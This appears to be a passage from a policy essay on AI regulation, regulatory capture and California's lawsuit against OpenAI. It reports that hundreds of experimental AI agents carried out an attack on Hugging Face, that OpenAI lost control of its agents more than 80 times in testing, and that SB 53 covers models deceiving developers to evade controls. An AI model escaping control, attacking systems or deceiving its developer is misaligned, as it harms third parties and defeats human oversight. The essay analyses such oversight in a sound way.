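California collects more income tax when the labs succeed. Anthropic's employees held shares worth about $232 billion when the company listed. If they all lived in California, sold a tenth of those shares and paid the state's top rate of 13.3% on the full amount, the state would collect about $3.1 billion, roughly 3,000 times the largest fine for one violation of SB 53. The state also wants the companies to stay. When Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the conditions he had won from OpenAI in 2025, he listed its commitment to remain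 in California alongside those on safety (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

### Two theories about industry and regulation

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A government can subsidize an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. In return, the industry offers politicians votes and money.

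An industry can have more influence over regulation than the public does because its gains are concentrated. If a rule earns five companies $200 million a year each and costs 300 million people about $3 each, every company has reason to hire a team of lobbyists, but almost nobody will study a bill to save $3. Stigler's evidence included the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railroads competed less with trucking, as he would expect if the states were responding to organized interests.

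Parts of AI policy fit Stigler's theory. The Accord's signatories will meet regularly to set their own safety standards. One of the task force's vice chairs, Scott Kupor, used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, although that doesn't prove he favors the firm. But Stigler was mainly explaining why industries seek regulation that protects them from competition, and most of the AI money in the 2026 elections has gone toward having fewer rules.

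A separate theory is that large companies welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Even an honestly enforced rule would give them this advantage, so they don't need to capture the regulator. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company with revenue of $47 billion and 20% for one with revenue of $100 million. Karpf suspects Anthropic of something similar, because Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

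The state laws provide little support for this theory. In California and New York, developers with less than $500 million in revenue have lighter duties, so the heaviest costs fall on the companies that can best afford them. Large labs also oppose some rules. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires companies to disclose information about their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

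Any effective safety rule costs careless companies more than careful ones, so careful companies usually gain from it. A rule deserves more suspicion if its costs depend on a company's size rather than on how dangerous its models are.

### Rules that passed anyway

The industry's money has not prevented states from passing AI laws. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although many technology companies and investors had supported the ban. New York finalized the RAISE Act after Leading the Future had begun campaigning against its sponsor. Illinois then required outside audits, which neither of the earlier laws had done. The industry's opponents have secured rules and influenced some of their contents, but they have had less success on penalties and the power to stop a release.

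Some evidence also suggests that companies change their conduct to comply. xAI released its framework just before SB 53 took effect, which suggests that the law affected what the company published, though that is easier to change than its training plans. Italy's order is stronger evidence, because OpenAI withdrew a working product and altered it.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. On September 29, the day the companies signed the Accord, the state served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued OpenAI on November 16. Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from practices he considers risky, according to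 Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face days later. The state blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety." It also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its internal policies and answered subpoenas mostly with public information.

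Pusateri, OpenAI's spokesman, said the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab has identified. He also pointed to the detailed reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

The investigation has already produced information that the public didn't have. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Press reports had put the number of incidents at more than a dozen, though the two counts may use different definitions.

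California brought the case under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than frontier AI, rather than under SB 53. The Hugging Face attack may not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The only other qualifying incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Legislators narrowed several types of incident to those that cause actual harm when they amended the bill, according to a committee page of the California State Assembly.

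The older laws may also be more expensive for OpenAI. California's unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have some freedom in how they count violations. If a court counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion.

The lawsuit is good evidence that the industry hasn't captured every regulator. California sued one of its most valuable companies, which had promised to stay in the state, while that company was raising money. The lawsuit doesn't yet show that oversight constrains a lab. OpenAI paused training and improved its monitoring in August, before the subpoena and the lawsuit, and it might have made the same changes without either.

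### Oversight that is hard to absorb

A power to block releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the models that carried it out were experimental versions that OpenAI hadn't released. To prevent such an attack, oversight would have to cover training and internal use. SB 53 requires summaries of the risks from internal use, but the company writes them and the state can't halt the work they describe.

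A rule about how labs monitor models during training does more to change their behavior if it can delay the training. If a lab only has to publish a description of its monitoring, a lab with poor monitoring can describe it accurately, or promise to improve it, and start training on the planned date. Suppose instead that a lab can't start a large training run until a government-appointed evaluator has confirmed that the monitoring covers the whole run. A lab with poor monitoring would then have to fix it or wait, while a careful lab could still start on time.

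The second version is harder for a company to absorb because someone outside it makes the decision before the dangerous work begins, using evidence the company can't withhold and a standard it can't rewrite when the standard becomes inconvenient. A fine could support such a rule, but it would have to grow with the company's revenue, because a company that can raise $100 billion in a week can pay almost any fixed amount.

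Stronger powers also carry risks. An evaluator may be slow or wrong, and unnecessary delays would keep useful products from customers. Companies would also gain more from capturing the regulator. If a two-month delay would cost a lab a tenth of its revenue for that period, or about $770 million at an annual rate of $47 billion, the lab would have far more reason to influence an official who can impose the delay than one who only files reports.

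Having several independent regulators offers some protection, because a company would have to win over all of them. This is roughly the present situation, since the attorneys general and the European Commission can each act alone and states have their own laws. A single federal law that overrode the states would be simpler to follow and could be stricter, but it would leave companies with only one American regulator to persuade.
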